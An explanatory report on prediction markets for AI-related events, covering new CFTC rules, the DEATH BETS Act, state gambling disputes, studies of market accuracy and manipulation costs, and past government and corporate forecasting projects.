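On 23 November 2026, the CFTC published a final reporting rule for event contracts in which traders deposit the full amount they could lose. The rule requires exchanges to record traders' employers. A regulator could then search for Lab A employees who had traded in the Model X contract, instead of trying to identify who placed an anonymous winning bet.

The old reporting arrangements rested on staff letters dating from 2017. CFTC chairman Michael Selig called such letters "band-aids for unworkable regulations" (CNA, *CFTC finalises permanent data-reporting rules for event contracts*). The new requirements will be phased in, according to the National Law Review (2026). Some take effect 60 days after the rule is published in the Federal Register, one group a year after publication, and others no earlier than 26 July 2027. A separate guidebook explains how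 to report information that identifies traders.

Employer records should help catch careless insiders, but not an engineer who tips off a friend, uses her brother's account or trades on a foreign site. They could also deter honest people. A Lab A employee who wants to bet on national unemployment may decide not to trade because she doesn't want her name on a regulator's list, and the market would lose a well-informed opinion that she was free to share. The records still seem worthwhile, because if ordinary traders believe that insiders will be caught, market makers can quote narrower spreads, which benefits every lawful trader.

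### Which AI contracts can an exchange list?

Most AI contracts face no special obstacle. A federal statute lets the CFTC block event contracts that involve certain activities if it finds the contracts contrary to the public interest. Cleary Gottlieb's *The CFTC Proposes Rules in Connection With the Special Rule* lists these activities as activity unlawful under federal or state law, terrorism, assassination, war, gaming, and similar activities that the CFTC adds by rule. Releasing a model, passing a benchmark, and laying off bookkeepers fall into none of these categories.

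The CFTC approved a final rule on how it will use this power on 4 December. EconoTimes' *CFTC Establishes 90-Day Review Process for Certain Event Contracts* (2026) sets out the timetable:

- The review must begin within 10 days of the contract's listing.
- The exchange gets the CFTC's written concerns by day 15 and can propose changes or safeguards by day 30.
- The official in charge of market oversight may recommend a decision by day 60, and the exchange can respond by day 70.
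- The Commission may issue a final order by day 90. If it doesn't, the contract can stay listed.

The CFTC will weigh a contract's value for insurance and price discovery against the risks of manipulation, disputed settlement and misuse of confidential information. A sponsor of a contract on AI-run cyberattacks could reasonably argue that utilities and insurers could use the price. But because the attack would be a crime, the contract would probably face review, and traders might wait three months to learn whether the CFTC would allow it. The CFTC expects to rule against the overwhelming majority of contracts that settle directly on terrorism, assassination or war.

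The review doesn't cover the AI contracts with the worst insider problem. Lab A's employees know far more about Model X than about future cyberattacks, but a contract on the model's release involves none of the listed activities. The exchange must still follow the general rules against fraud and manipulation, but it doesn't have to show that the contract's public value outweighs the risk of leaks.

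The rule takes effect 60 days after publication in the Federal Register. Adam Schiff, a Democratic senator from California, has said he will ask Congress to overturn it, according to Hindustan Times' *US backs prediction markets with new rules on betting*. Such a measure would have to survive a presidential veto.

### Would the DEATH BETS Act ban bets on AI catastrophe?

Schiff is also the main sponsor of the DEATH BETS Act, which would replace some of the CFTC's discretion with a flat ban. The Senate passed the bill on 19 November, and the House has until 3 January to approve it before the current Congress ends. According to The Block's *Senate passes 'Death Bets Act' to ban prediction market contracts* (2026), it would ban contracts tied to death, terrorism, assassination and war. Schiff argued that such contracts "create rampant opportunities for insider trading" and ignore national security.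 The bill applies to exchanges registered with the CFTC and adds no penalties.

The bill's effect on AI contracts depends mainly on its wording about death. The version Schiff introduced in March, the U.S. Senate's *DEATH BETS Act* (2026), covered any contract that refers to an individual's death or "could otherwise be construed as correlating closely to an individual's death". A court could read that as covering a contract on whether an AI accident will kill at least 100 people, since the contract can't pay out unless individuals die. The wording could even cover a substitute, such as a contract on insurance claims from the accident.

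Accounts differ on which deaths the version the Senate passed covers. This Week in Gambling says the deaths of individuals, while UA.News says the deaths of specific individuals. The narrower version would ban a contract on whether a named chief executive will die this year but could allow one on a mass-casualty accident. The broader version would probably ban the accident contract too.

The table applies both sets of rules to hypothetical AI contracts. The entries are interpretations, and neither the CFTC nor a court has ruled on such contracts.

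| Contract | CFTC's December rule | DEATH BETS Act |
|---|---|---|
| Lab A releases Model X by 1 March | No special review | Not covered |
| Customer service employment falls by 10% | No special review | Not covered |
| An AI-run cyberattack cuts off a city's power | Review likely, because the attack is a crime | Covered if the attack counts as terrorism or war |
| An army uses a fully autonomous weapon in battle | CFTC expects to block nearly all such contracts | Covered |
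| An AI accident kills at least 100 people | Review if the accident involves a listed activity | Depends on the wording about deaths |
| AI causes human extinction | Depends on how the contract defines the event | Depends on the wording about deaths |

The public would lose little from a ban on extinction contracts, because their prices are almost useless for estimating the danger. A ban on contracts about smaller disasters would deprive the public of useful information. Money would still have value after an accident that killed 100 people, so traders would have a reason to estimate the risk honestly, and insurers and hospitals could use the estimate.

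There is a decent moral case for accepting that loss. Blanche Lincoln, the former senator who wrote the 2010 provision, said at the time that it should stop people from profiting from "devastating events". In an April 2026 letter to the CFTC, she proposed a more careful rule that would prohibit contracts referring directly to specific acts of terrorism, assassinations of named people and military operations, but allow contracts that help people manage real economic risks. A contract on power cuts from cyberattacks could pass that test if businesses used it as insurance. Congress could also allow contracts on broad AI accident statistics, where no single trader could profit much by causing one more accident.

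### Are these contracts gambling?

More than a dozen states have taken action against Kalshi for allegedly breaking their gambling laws. The states say prediction markets avoid gambling taxes and let minors bet. The CFTC says event contracts are swaps, a kind of financial derivative, and so fall under federal law. The agency and the Justice Department have sued several states, including Utah, Arkansas and Louisiana, to stop them from enforcing their own rules. In October, the CFTC proposed to write its claim of exclusive authority into regulation, according to Law360's *CFTC Proposes Rules To Codify Prediction Market Authority*.

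The courts disagree, and the dispute may end up at the Supreme Court. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, has held that Nevada can regulate sports betting on these markets. In its December rule, the CFTC tries to help the exchanges by narrowing the definition of "gaming". The Block's *CFTC moves to cement sports betting oversight with public interest rule* (2026) explains that the agency now defines gaming as the game itself and rejects a definition based on betting. If any bet counted as gaming, every event contract might need a public-interest review, including one on the number of bookkeepers. Under the new definition, a contract on a football match involves gaming, but one on Model X does not. A contract on whether an AI program will beat the world chess champion probably involves gaming too.

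Kalshi's general counsel called the rule a "game-changer" for the litigation, but the head of the casinos' trade association expects the CFTC to lose in court. The DEATH BETS Act won't resolve the sports disputes, because senators amended it so that it doesn't affect them. Schiff's separate bill on sports and casino-style contracts is still in committee.

The legal dispute between states and exchanges is mostly about sports, but it also affects AI contracts. If the states win only the right to regulate sports contracts, exchanges could still list AI questions nationwide, but they might lose much of the income that could subsidize those markets. A broader ruling that event contracts are gambling would be far worse, since an exchange might then need permission from each state to list a market that few people want to trade in, such as one on AI and jobs.

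Elsewhere, many governments apply gambling law to event contracts that pay real money. Britain licenses betting exchanges such as Betfair through its Gambling Commission. France's gambling regulator led Polymarket to block French users from betting in late 2024, and Singapore blocked the site in January 2025. Such restrictions shut out informed people who live near AI laboratories or chip factories in those countries. Insiders who live abroad may still face charges under American law, as prosecutors in New York charged the Google engineer, who lives in Switzerland. Metaculus and Manifold avoid most gambling restrictions because their users don't stake real money.

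## Checking whether a price can be trusted

Suppose an official finds an AI contract trading at 70 cents. Before quoting that as a 70% chance, she would want to know how often contracts at that price have paid out and how much money it would have taken to push the price there. Researchers have studied both questions for elections and several other subjects, but have published far less about AI.

### What the 2024 election percentages measure

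*Prediction Markets?* (Clinton and Huang, 2025) reports well-known accuracy figures for more than 2,500 political markets from the last five weeks of the 2024 US presidential campaign. PredictIt got 93% of its markets right, Kalshi 78% and Polymarket 67%. A later version of the paper specifies that the prices used were from the eve of the election. A market counted as right if its price was on the correct side of 50 cents, so a winning contract at 51 cents counted as much as one at 99.

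These percentages depend heavily on how hard the questions were. If a perfectly calibrated exchange lists 100 contracts at 95 cents, 95 of them pay out and it scores 95%. If another perfectly calibrated exchange lists 100 contracts at 67 cents, 67 pay out and it scores 67%. The second exchange's prices are just as trustworthy, but its events were less predictable.

The real exchanges did list different questions. Good Authority's *The perils of election prediction markets* (2025) explains that Kalshi and especially Polymarket offered niche markets, such as whether a candidate would say a particular word in a speech, and that these were the least accurate. Once Clinton and Huang accounted for the type of market, Kalshi and Polymarket did not differ significantly in accuracy, though PredictIt was still more accurate than both.

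The order reverses on a single shared question. Crane and Strumpf calculated daily Brier scores, where lower is better, for the final month of the presidential race.

| Exchange | Political markets on the right side of 50 cents | Brier score for the presidential race |
|---|---|---|
| PredictIt | 93% | 0.219 |
| Kalshi | 78% | 0.185 |
| Polymarket | 67% | 0.166 |

This doesn't show that Polymarket was the best forecaster either. All three markets were predicting one event, and Polymarket gave Donald Trump the highest chance, averaging 59.5% against 53% on PredictIt. If Kamala Harris had won, Polymarket would have scored worse than PredictIt, at about 0.35 against 0.28. Crane and Strumpf also scored seven battleground states, but Trump won them all, so they add less evidence than they seem to. The same caution applies to the finding that markets beat the poll-based models, which gave Trump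 50% to 51%. In 19 Senate races, where results were more varied, Kalshi and Polymarket both scored 0.090 and the best poll-based model scored 0.094.

Kalshi's head of media relations objected to the 78% figure, telling DL News (*Are Polymarket and Kalshi as reliable as they say?*) that calibration is the true test of accuracy and that Kalshi passes it almost perfectly. He was right that the percentages don't measure calibration. Clinton replied that accuracy wasn't really the point of the paper. He said its main finding was that exchanges priced the same contract differently and that their daily price changes were largely unrelated. On 62 of the 65 days before the election, the prices of a Trump and a Harris contract did not add up to a dollar. In 58% of Polymarket's national presidential markets, prices tended to fall the day after they rose.

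This inefficiency is tolerable for someone who wants a rough probability, since Polymarket's price for Trump averaged only 2.4 points above Kalshi's in the final month. It is a bigger problem for someone trying to explain a two-point change in price from one day to the next, because the price may have moved without any news.

### The same price can mean different things

Calibration varies a good deal between subjects. Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, used 353 million trades in 429,000 contracts on Kalshi and Polymarket to estimate how often contracts at each price paid out. The estimates come from this equation:

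ln(P / (1 − P)) = a + b × ln(p / (1 − p))

Here p is the price and P is the share of contracts at that price that paid out. The number a measures a general tilt toward Yes or No. If a is zero and b is 1, prices match payout shares. If b is above 1, prices are too close to 50 cents, so favorites win more often than their prices imply and outsiders win less often. If b is below 1, prices are too extreme.

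The table gives b for Kalshi contracts. The last column shows the probability implied by a 70-cent price between a week and a month before the result, calculated from b with a = 0.

| Subject | b in the last hour | b from a week to a month before | b more than a month before | What 70¢ meant a week to a month before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 1.34 | 1.83 | 1.73 | 83% |
| Finance | 0.96 | 1.42 | 1.20 | 77% |
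| Sport | 1.10 | 1.24 | 1.74 | 74% |
| Weather | 0.69 | 1.20 | 1.37 | 73% |
| Entertainment | 0.81 | 1.11 | 0.96 | 72% |
| Cryptocurrency | 0.99 | 1.09 | 1.36 | 72% |

Prices were generally too close to 50 cents when the result was further away in time, as expected given the costs of waiting. Across subjects and trade sizes, b averaged 0.99 in the last hour and 1.32 when the result was more than a month away. When b is 1.32, a contract priced at 10 cents has only about a 5% chance of paying out.

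Politics was the worst-calibrated subject, with an average gap of 11.7 points between prices and how often the events happened, compared with 0.7 for cryptocurrency. Yet politics also had the best (lowest) Brier score, 0.119 against 0.185 for sport. Political prices separated likely events from unlikely ones very well, though they understated the chances of the likely ones, so a reader could learn more from a badly calibrated election market than from a well-calibrated football market.

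Converting every political price with this table would be risky. A few large events, such as the 2024 election, probably have a large effect on the political figures, and Le estimates that roughly half of the variation in b across subjects, horizons and trade sizes is statistical noise. Using the political figures for a contract on an AI law would be even riskier, because nobody knows whether such contracts behave like election contracts.

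### Markets against the weather forecast

Comparing a market with the best free forecast is often more useful than checking whether the market is calibrated. Weather is unusually well suited to this comparison because there is a new result every day and the government publishes its own forecasts. *Prediction Markets Beat the Weather Forecast on Tomorrow's High Temperature* (Crosier, 2026) compared Kalshi's temperature markets with six public forecasts in seven American cities, covering 7,590 city-days in total.

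Kalshi divides the possible temperatures into bands and lists a contract on each. Crosier multiplied each band's central temperature by its price and added the results to get the market's average forecast. An hour after trading opened, on the day before the one being forecast, the market's root-mean-square error (a measure of typical error that gives large misses extra weight) was 2.44°F, about 10% smaller than the 2.70°F of the best single public forecast. The market's advantage was largest in places and seasons where the weather was hard to predict, and it had no advantage in Miami, where the weather changes little from day to day.

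Most of that lead disappears if the official takes the trouble to combine the public forecasts. Crosier combined all six, giving each the weight that had worked best on earlier days, and the market's error was only 3% smaller than the combination's. Traders can read all six forecasts before they bet, so they ought to do at least as well as the combination, and the extra 3% is a fair measure of what they add.

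Temperature markets are close to ideal for forecasting because traders find out the next day whether they were right, and the outcome is a thermometer reading. A trader betting on which company will have the best AI model in December gets one result a year, and the methods that worked last year may be out of date. The success of temperature markets shows what markets can do when traders get constant practice, but people betting on AI get much less practice.

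### Does more trading make a price more accurate?

The evidence on whether markets with more trading are more accurate looks contradictory. Clinton and Huang found that they were not, after controlling for the type of question. Schwarz, in Asterisk, found that higher volume was associated with greater accuracy, but only in markets that lasted at least 90 days.

Schwarz began with about 194,000 markets on Kalshi and Polymarket. He removed sport, cryptocurrency prices, entertainment and other subjects he considered useless, which left 13,500, and then used his company's AI tools to pick out 6,797 that might help somebody. Of these, 5,703 had settled. Markets lasting 90 days or more made up about a quarter of the sample. The link between volume and accuracy appeared on both exchanges and among the markets he had rejected. The link was not statistically significant in shorter markets, but this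 does not show that volume makes no difference in them.

Mancino and colleagues provide a third result, but they don't use "well-calibrated" in the usual sense. They ranked 679 of Polymarket's largest markets by attention, a mixture of money traded, number of transactions and number of traders. They called a market "well-calibrated" if its price seven days before the result was within 25 cents of the eventual payout. A contract correctly priced at 50 cents fails this test whatever happens. The contract on Trump also failed, because Polymarket gave him a 66.7% chance a week before he won.

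By this test, 89% of the markets with the most attention did well, compared with 71% of the rest. When the results are weighted by money, the markets with the most attention did worse, at 65% compared with 73%, mainly because the 2024 presidential election drew an enormous amount of trading and was hard to predict.

Several things explain the disagreement between these studies:

- People like to bet on close contests. A popular market on a close contest will have larger errors than an obscure market on a near-certainty, even if its extra traders are improving the price.
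- A market can be quiet because its price is already right. As *Building the truth machine* points out, nobody has a reason to put new money into a market when there is no error to profit from.
- Large bets aren't always well informed. In Kalshi's political markets, Le found that trades of more than 100 contracts took place at prices further from the true frequencies than single-contract trades did, though the same pattern on Polymarket was too uncertain to rely on.
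- Experts may need time to arrive. Schwarz suggests this as a reason why volume helps only in longer markets.

The fairest comparison would be between markets on the same question with different amounts of money. The closest example is the 24 House races in which Kalshi did worse than a poll-based model. Those contracts drew $236,000 in total, while Kalshi's Senate contracts drew $10.1 million and did slightly better than the same model. But the House contracts had been open for only six days, and Crane and Strumpf acknowledge that they can't tell whether thin trading or a bad week explains the result.

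Aktuğ and Torul (2026) compared nine betting platforms during the 2024 election to see which reflected news first. They attributed nearly 85% of price discovery, the process by which new information gets into prices, to Polymarket and Betfair. Kalshi had a noticeable share within weeks of opening its election markets.

Trading volume seems a reasonable guide to which price is more accurate when two exchanges price the same question under the same rules, but a poor guide when the questions differ. The millions of dollars traded on which company has the best AI suggest that moving that price would be expensive, but they don't make it more accurate than the price in a much smaller market on a new data center.

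### The record on AI questions

None of these studies reports accuracy for AI markets separately. Schwarz counted the money traded on AI and criticized the questions, but his accuracy results cover all his useful markets together. Le put Polymarket's contracts on technology launches into a group called "Other", which the calibration figures leave out. Chen and colleagues found Manifold's markets on outside events nearly calibrated, but those markets mix technology releases with elections and sport. Somebody may have scored a set of settled AI markets separately, but an official can't learn from the large studies how far to trust an AI price.

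Anyone could start such a record by listing every settled AI contract, noting its midpoint price 30 days before settlement, and comparing the prices with the results. There are few contracts, though. Suppose 40 of them had been priced at about 70 cents. If the prices were perfectly calibrated, 28 would pay out on average, but any number from 22 to 34 would be unsurprising. Readers therefore couldn't use the record to tell a well-calibrated market from one whose prices were ten points off.

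Many AI contracts also concern the same event. The day before the Astra launch, for example, Kalshi's GPT-6 contract fell to 17 cents while its Astra contracts stayed at 93 cents or more. At those prices, the first would get a Brier score of 0.69 and the second 0.005, where lower is better. Scoring only one of them could make the market look either very inaccurate or very accurate, and scoring both would still provide evidence about only one launch.

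The nearest substitute for a market record is a set of paid forecasts about AI benchmarks, and forecasters did badly on these. In 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, commissioned a prize contest from the forecasting company Hypermind. The forecasters expected the best AI score on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, to be about 13% by June 2022, but it was about 50%. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, they expected 57% and the best model scored 67.5%. However, progress on making image recognition resistant to deliberate tricks was slightly slower than they expected.

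The Forecasting Research Institute found a similar error in forecasts from its 2022 tournament. Superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and subject experts gave it 8.6%. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. Across four AI benchmarks, superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of 9.7% and experts 24.6%. The two groups were about equally accurate over the whole tournament, so their overall scores would not show that the experts did better on AI.

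Neither project was a market, and both asked for forecasts a year or more ahead. Traders can correct a market price as soon as a surprising model appears, and one trader who expects rapid progress can move the price without persuading a panel. But many traders read the same forecasts and may be similarly cautious. An official could reasonably suspect that a low price on an AI milestone is too low, but she shouldn't correct it by a fixed amount, because forecasters have had years to learn from these mistakes and may now overestimate progress.

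### What it costs to push a price

Accuracy studies describe large groups of prices, so they can't show whether someone has distorted a particular price. Hall and Paschal's test in *Building the truth machine* is a better guide to that risk. It measures how much money it takes to move a price by five cents, and only 1.3% of political markets passed.

The invented order book for Model X shows how cheaply a trader can move a price by five cents. The best bid was 42 cents, and sellers were asking 45 cents for 200 contracts, 48 for another 300 and 52 for the next 500, so the midpoint was 43.5 cents. Someone who wanted the release to look more likely could buy the first 500 contracts for $234 and then post a bid of 45 cents. That would raise the best ask to 52 cents and the midpoint to 48.5 cents, five cents higher than before.

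She wouldn't lose the whole $234, because she would own the contracts. If the true chance was 43.5%, they would be worth $217.50 on average, so the manipulation would cost her $16.50 before fees. Anyone who disagreed could sell to her at 45 cents, but the expected profit would be only 1.5 cents a contract, so perhaps nobody would bother.

Hall and Paschal warn that their figures are estimates, because some traders run programs that post offers only when the price moves. Moving a price can therefore cost more than the order book shows.

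Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, made random trades in 817 markets on Manifold and recorded the prices every hour. Random trades contain no information about the events, so well-informed traders should have reversed their effects on prices. The effects faded somewhat but were still visible 60 days later. Markets were harder to manipulate if they had more traders, more volume, or an outside source of probability estimates.

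Manifold uses play money, so its traders had less reason to fix the errors than they would on Kalshi. But the reward for fixing a small error in a thin real-money market may be only a few dollars, so the result probably carries over to such markets. The finding about outside estimates is a particular worry for AI, because a trader who sees an odd price in an election market can check the polls, but has no similar source to check on whether Lab A will release Model X by March.

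Attempts to manipulate a price can also make it more accurate. Chen and colleagues cite research showing that manipulators can attract informed traders, who profit by correcting them. This only works if informed people with money are watching the market, as they were during the 2024 election.

Even then, outsiders found it hard to tell manipulation from conviction. One trader, known as Théo, had about $42 million in bets on a Republican victory across four Polymarket accounts, according to DL News, and at one point held more than 20% of the shares that would pay if Trump won. The economist Rajiv Sethi suggested that manipulation probably explained the high price for Trump, then withdrew the suggestion two weeks later when the trader's identity and motive became known. A reader can infer from a huge bet that the price depends heavily on one person, but not whether that person is right.

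Some price jumps fade even when nobody is manipulating the market. After the presidential debate in June 2024, Polymarket's price for Trump rose by 11.1 cents, but four hours later it was only 2 cents above its starting point. After the attempt to assassinate him in July, it rose by 10.9 cents and stayed there. *Price as Focal Point* (Nechepurenko, 2026) uses the two cases to argue that readers should care more about how long a move lasts than about how big it is. That is also good advice for AI launches, when excited traders may react to a demonstration before anyone has tested the model.

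### Reading one AI price

Polymarket's market on Anthropic's value when it goes public is a good exercise because the same page shows both a fairly clear price and a very unclear one. These are three of its eight possible answers on 4 November 2026, with prices in cents.

| Valuation | Price of Yes | Price of No | Implied bid for Yes | Midpoint | Total traded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1.50–1.75 trillion | 68.3 | 37.3 | 62.7 | 65.5 | $67,976 |
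| $1.75–2.00 trillion | 21.0 | 85.0 | 15.0 | 18.0 | $127,216 |
| $2.00–2.25 trillion | 11.1 | 96.8 | 3.2 | 7.15 | $52,326 |

The price of Yes is the ask, and 100 cents minus the price of No is the bid. Traders therefore put the probability of the first band between about 63% and 68%, and the midpoint of 65.5% is a fair summary. The gap between bid and ask is 5.6 cents, or about 9% of the midpoint.

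The price of the third band is much less clear. Its bid is 100 − 96.8 = 3.2 cents and its ask is 11.1 cents, so the gap is 7.9 cents, which is larger than the midpoint. A reporter could give the chance as 3% by quoting the bid or 11% by quoting the ask. Polymarket displayed 7%, which looks as precise as the 66% it displayed for the first band. Readers could not detect the problem from the total traded, because the third band had attracted three-quarters as much money as the first.

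An investor might care more about whether the valuation will exceed $1.75 trillion. Four bands cover that range, and the two above $2.25 trillion each had a midpoint below half a cent. The four midpoints add up to about 26%. The bids add up to 19 cents and the asks to 33, so "roughly one in four" is about as precise as the estimate should be.

The long-horizon problem is probably small here. Anthropic reportedly planned to start marketing its shares in mid-November 2026, so traders could expect their money back fairly soon, even though the market could stay open until the end of 2027. A careful sentence for a briefing would be: "On 4 November 2026, offers on Polymarket implied a 63% to 68% chance that Anthropic would go public at a value of $1.50 to $1.75 trillion."

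### A checklist for quoting a price

- Quote the event that the contract settles on. "OpenAI will announce AGI" is a different claim from "AGI will exist".
- Name the exchange and give the date, plus the time if news is breaking. Say so if the traders use play money, or if the number comes from a forecasting platform where nobody trades.
- Give the bid and the ask, or the midpoint with the gap. If the gap is more than 10 cents, don't reduce it to a single number.
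- Open the order book and work out what a five-cent move would cost. If the answer is a few hundred dollars, leave the price out or tell readers how thin the market is.
- After a sudden jump, wait several hours and check the price again. Don't look for a cause if the change is smaller than the gap between bid and ask.
- Look for the same question on another exchange, or for an independent forecast. If they disagree, compare the rules before concluding that the traders disagree.
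- Check how well prices on that subject have done with the same amount of time left. For AI, say that the track record is thin, and don't borrow the record of election or weather markets.
- If the payout is years away, or money might be worth less when it comes, warn that the price may be far from what traders believe.
- Find out whether one trader holds a large share of the contracts, and whether anyone who can trade also controls the outcome.

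## Getting the price to the people who decide

An official who never opens Kalshi may still see its prices in a newspaper, on television or in a chatbot's answer. Schwarz concludes in Asterisk that the main bottleneck has shifted from producing good forecasts to getting them to people who could use them. Exchanges are now reaching a much larger audience, though mostly with prices on sport, war and the economy.

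### How prices reach the public

Google announced in November 2025 that Google Finance would include prices from the exchanges Kalshi and Polymarket. CNN and CNBC agreed in December to use Kalshi's data, and Dow Jones, which publishes the Wall Street Journal, made a similar agreement with Polymarket in January 2026.

Journalists also quote prices on big stories. Schwarz's examples include Reuters on a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, Bloomberg on the Supreme Court and tariffs, and the Wall Street Journal on a ceasefire in the Iran war. On 11 March 2026, the Financial Times reported that the Polymarket odds of US inflation reaching 2.8% had passed 90% after the war escalated. But Schwarz hasn't seen a news story that began with a market price. In January 2026, Alexander complained in *Mantic Monday* that articles on the Iranian protests didn't mention the market on the Supreme Leader's removal,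 although readers would wonder whether the protests would succeed.

In July 2026, OpenAI began showing Kalshi's odds on World Cup matches in ChatGPT's search results (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI is showing Kalshi's World Cup odds inside ChatGPT*). The odds carried the label "Source: Kalshi" but no link to the exchange, and users couldn't place bets.

That label is enough for a football match, because everyone knows what winning means, but it would be far from enough for Kalshi's contract on AGI, which pays out on an announcement by OpenAI. OpenAI would also have a conflict of interest in choosing which odds about itself to show. A chatbot could still be a good way to present AI prices, since it can explain a contract's rules and answer follow-up questions.

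The prediction market prices on AI that newspapers do print tend to be about share sales and which company is ahead, as in The Korea Times' article on Anthropic's IPO. Some of these prices are useful to investors, but they don't help a legislator who wants to know whether AI will cause job losses.

### Quoting a price and acting on it

When a journalist quotes a price, we learn only that the journalist found it interesting. To show that the price affected a decision, we would need to know who made the decision and what they would have done without the price. Schwarz describes one such case. In February 2020, he learned about Covid from Metaculus and cancelled a trip that would have left him stranded.

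The evidence that institutions use market prices is much weaker. The Council on Foreign Relations pointed out that in June 2025, prediction markets gave a 58% chance of American strikes on Iran within the week, while many Middle East experts dismissed the possibility. The bombers were in fact on their way. An official could have used that price, but the example doesn't show that any did.

Schwarz, a former chief technology officer of Metaculus, writes that the site has produced thousands of well-calibrated forecasts over more than ten years, with "minimal institutional impact". He now sells a rival product, but his old job put him in a good position to know who used the forecasts. If he is right, making AI markets more accurate won't be enough to get governments to use them.

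Clear cases of a government changing an AI policy because of a market price are hard to find. But governments have paid for several forecasting projects, some of which covered AI.

### The Pentagon's Policy Analysis Market

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, began funding prediction markets in 2001. The best-known project was the Policy Analysis Market, which Hanson, a member of its team, describes in *The Policy Analysis Market (and FutureMAP) Archive*. Traders would have forecast political instability, economic growth and military activity in eight countries in and around the Middle East. They could also have bet on combinations, such as how stable Saudi Arabia would be if American troops left.

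An early trial went badly, with a dozen students making only about a dozen real-money trades over a few days. The team then built a program that always quoted a price, and in laboratory tests it was more accurate than the alternatives. The $50,000 budget for subsidizing traders limited individual bets to a few tens of dollars.

The program was due to start on 1 September 2003 with 100 testers, who would each get $100. On 28 July, two senators accused the Pentagon of planning to let people bet on terrorist attacks. One of them, Ron Wyden, called the program "a federal betting parlor on atrocities and terrorism", according to *A CASE FOR TERROR FUTURES?* (2003). The secretary of defense cancelled it the next morning.

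Hanson says the accusation was false and that nobody in Congress asked whether the team could drop the offending parts. But the project's website had used the assassination of Yasser Arafat and a North Korean missile attack as sample questions. DARPA's *FUTUREMAP PROGRAM CANCELED* (2003) also described the wider program as an attempt to predict and prevent terrorist attacks. So the senators' interpretation was understandable, even though most of the planned questions were about other things.

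The market's cancellation shows how quickly a few lurid examples can end a government project, so an agency that wants a market on AI and employment would be unwise to advertise it with a question about AI killing people. The cancellation is not evidence about how well the market would have forecast, because it never opened.

### SciCast

IARPA, which funds research for the intelligence agencies, later paid for SciCast, a market on science and technology. Users set probabilities directly, and Hanson's formula determined what each change cost them. Questions included what Google Glass would cost at its general release.

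George Mason University's *SciCast Annual Report (2015)* lists more than 11,000 registrations, 129,000 forecasts and 1,275 questions by May 2015. SciCast was 18–23% more accurate than an unweighted average of its own users' estimates. IARPA's *Forecasting Science & Technology (ForeST)* claims a lead of "up to 40%" over other benchmarks, presumably the best result rather than the typical one.

Getting people to take part was harder. The team wanted at least 150 trades a day but couldn't sustain that number. In a four-month experiment, questions had three times as much activity in months when forecasts on them could win rewards, and those forecasts added about forty times as much information.

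IARPA's program was due to end in June 2015. According to WordDisk's *SciCast*, a copy of an encyclopedia article, the site closed temporarily after losing its main IARPA funding and had not reopened by January 2016, although a new sponsor had been expected that autumn. SciCast had shown it could improve on a simple average, but apparently nobody needed the forecasts enough to take over the costs in time.

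### From Georgetown to RAND

In 2020, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) began Foretell, a project that tried to make forecasts more useful to policymakers. It used a forecasting platform instead of a market. Axios' *How crowd forecasting can predict the future* (2020) explains that crowds are good at predicting specific events in the near future but struggle with the large questions that policymakers ask. CSET therefore wrote three scenarios for the AI industry and US–China relations and broke them into smaller questions, whose answers could show which scenario was becoming more likely.

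In January 2022, Foretell became part of a larger program called INFER, according to CSET. The University of Maryland and the software company Cultivate Labs ran INFER with initial funding from Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker. INFER listed the intelligence agencies, the Defense Department and the State Department among the organizations it supported. RAND, a policy research institute, took over the program in 2024.

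RAND used the forecasts in at least one project on AI policy. Its researchers asked the crowd whether China could build its own advanced lithography tools, the machines that print circuits on chips, and compared the crowd's forecasts with those of RAND's analysts. According to RAND (2024), a researcher on the project expected the results to "help inform proposed policy actions". This use is closer to a decision than a newspaper quotation is, but the researcher only expected the results to inform advice, which officials might later ignore.

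In May 2025, RAND hoped to build the world's leading crowd forecasting operation on policy questions. It has since shut down its forecasting platform, and it didn't explain the decision in the closing notice. RAND's archive contains 200,901 forecasts from 3,433 people on 409 questions.

Forecasters on such platforms aren't always honest, even when no money is at stake. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021) proves that the scoring rule on Foretell and similar sites sometimes rewarded people for entering a much higher probability than they believed.

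Analysts may also resist crowd forecasts because they see them as a threat to their jobs or a criticism of their judgment. The Federation of American Scientists' *Collaborative Intelligence* recommends that intelligence agencies introduce these forecasts explicitly as an addition to ordinary analysis. It also suggests RAND's initiative as one possible host for a new pilot, but the initiative is no longer an option.

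### What the Federal Reserve paper found

Kalshi's economic markets are the most promising example of prices that a government could use, because traders are already interested and the government doesn't have to run anything. Diercks, Katz and Wright (2026), in *Kalshi and the Rise of Macro Markets*, compared these markets with the forecasts that economists normally use:

- On the day before each Federal Reserve meeting since 2022, the interest rate that Kalshi traders thought most likely was always the right one.
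- About 150 days ahead, Kalshi's average error on interest rates was very similar to that of the professional forecasters whom the New York Fed surveys.
- Kalshi was significantly more accurate than the Bloomberg consensus of economists on the main inflation figure, and about equally accurate on unemployment and on inflation without food and energy.

Kalshi prices update continuously, while the New York Fed's survey comes out about every six weeks. Kalshi is also the only market that gives probabilities across the full range of outcomes for economic growth and unemployment.

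Axios' *Kalshi prediction market data earns vote of confidence in Fed paper* (2026) called the study a credibility win for the industry. Only one of the study's three authors works at the Federal Reserve Board, and a disclaimer on its first page says that its conclusions don't imply the Board's agreement. The study recommends the data to policymakers, but it is not evidence that the Fed has set an interest rate differently because of Kalshi.

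The Fed also has to be careful about what it infers from a market on its own decisions. Officials can use a 90% chance of a rate cut to check whether traders have understood their speeches, but not to judge whether a cut is wise. If they did whatever the market expected, traders would be forecasting one another's trades.

AI policy has few questions like those about inflation and unemployment. Official figures for both come out every month, and banks already care about them. The college's contract on customer service jobs also uses official figures, but traders would wait a long time for a single result.

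### Why companies dropped their markets

Companies should find it easier to use forecasts, because the person who pays for a market can also act on its forecasts. Hewlett-Packard, Google, Eli Lilly, Ford and many others have tried internal markets, but very few kept them, even though some of the markets were accurate. Hewlett-Packard's reportedly beat the official sales forecasts by a wide margin.

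Companies usually dropped their prediction markets because the employee who had championed them changed jobs, managers preferred forecasts they could adjust, or some divisions wanted to control who saw their information. A manager at Lab A who has promised Model X by March may not want her staff to publish a forecast that gives her a 20% chance of meeting that date.

Employees can also change the result they are forecasting. Dimitrov and He (2019) point out that forecasters usually have little control over an election, but often have more control over results inside a company.

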